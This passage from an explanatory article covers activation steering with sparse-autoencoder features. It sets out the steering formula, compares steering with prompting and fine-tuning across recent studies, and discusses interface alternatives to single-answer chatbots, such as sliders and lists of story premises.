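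Inside a language model, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use a sparse autoencoder to find concepts in them. This is a small separate network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and then back again. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. Steering then takes four steps:

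1. Find a feature that is active on texts about the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, whose users had tagged them with subjects such as "baseball".
2. While the model writes, set that feature to a chosen strength at every token.
3. Convert the features back into activations, and add whatever the autoencoder had failed to reproduce, so that this information isn't lost.
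4. Pass the result to the next layer, and let the model continue.

The conversion back is linear, so the whole procedure simplifies to

x_new = x + (α − z) · d

where x is the original list of activations, z the feature's current strength, α the chosen strength and d the feature's direction. If the baseball feature has a strength of 20 and the user sets it to 100, the model gets 80 extra units of baseball. Other methods skip the autoencoder and find a direction in another way, for example by subtracting the average activations of texts without the concept from those of texts with it.

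Steering with autoencoder features has had modest results so far. AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark, found that telling the model what to include worked much better. Jørgensen and Hansen got better results from these features by choosing and labelling them more carefully. Their method came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but still did worse than a written prompt.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) is a broader comparison of 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning. Tests on two Gemma 2 models, using up to 500 concepts, measured how clearly the concept appeared and the side effects on fluency, knowledge, reasoning and safety. No method that altered activations expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. Stronger steering generally made the concept more pronounced and the side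 effects larger. With prompts in other languages, the concept often still appeared, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant.

This isn't quite a test of Lee's proposal. The Gemma models had been post-trained, which gave prompting an advantage it wouldn't have with a base model. Jørgensen and Hansen make the same point about AxBench. Lee wanted to steer mainly to bring back variety, but none of the 15 measures that Yang and colleagues used covers output diversity.

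Steering may also have more basic limits as a replacement for preference training. Turning up the features for "sonnet" and "cat" selects a form and a subject but doesn't make the sonnet good. A feature for good writing might exist, but someone would have to identify it by judging which texts are good, and their taste would then matter as much as an annotator's does now. A base model with the right concepts active also may not answer a question, keep to a word limit or respond "I don't know" when it lacks the information.

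Steering may also spoil the calibration that Lee wants to keep. When someone asks for a rainbow, a calibrated model should reproduce the mix of weather, light and composition found in photographs with rainbows. Forcing one feature to a fixed strength may not preserve that mix, because concepts inside a model overlap and changing one can change others.

Steering has one practical advantage over a prompt because its strength varies continuously. A writer can't easily ask for a story to be 15% gloomier, but she could move a slider. For now, that makes steering more plausible as an extra control on a trained model than as a substitute for training.

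### Showing more than one answer

*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) recommends sliders, among other alternatives to the usual chatbot design, in which a person types a request and gets one confident answer. The paper objects that this answer reflects choices about what to include, but the user doesn't see the other options and needs some skill at writing prompts to ask for them.

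Several other designs have been proposed. A visual map could let someone move through a range of outputs and see how each setting changes the result. Direct editing on a canvas, which Anthropic's Claude Design already offers, lets the user change part of an output without describing the change in words. A chatbot could keep its present form but give several different answers when a question has no single correct one.

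The paper argues for these designs but doesn't test them on users. Part of its evidence is a claim about two kinds of metaphor for time that Schaeffer and colleagues later corrected, though the underlying complaint about sameness still holds.

A better interface can't display variety that the generator doesn't produce, so Ghosh and colleagues' suggestion to offer several answers works only with a method that makes the answers differ. Twelve pictures of waterfalls give the user little choice if all twelve have rainbows. Ibrahim and colleagues' prompts, which had a model propose broad directions before writing, are one such method and require no retraining.

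Most people can look over twelve pictures in a few seconds, but reading twelve stories might take an hour. So for fiction, a tool could show twelve two-line premises and write out only the one the user picks. The user would then choose between ideas before any of them had the polish that tends to win comparisons.
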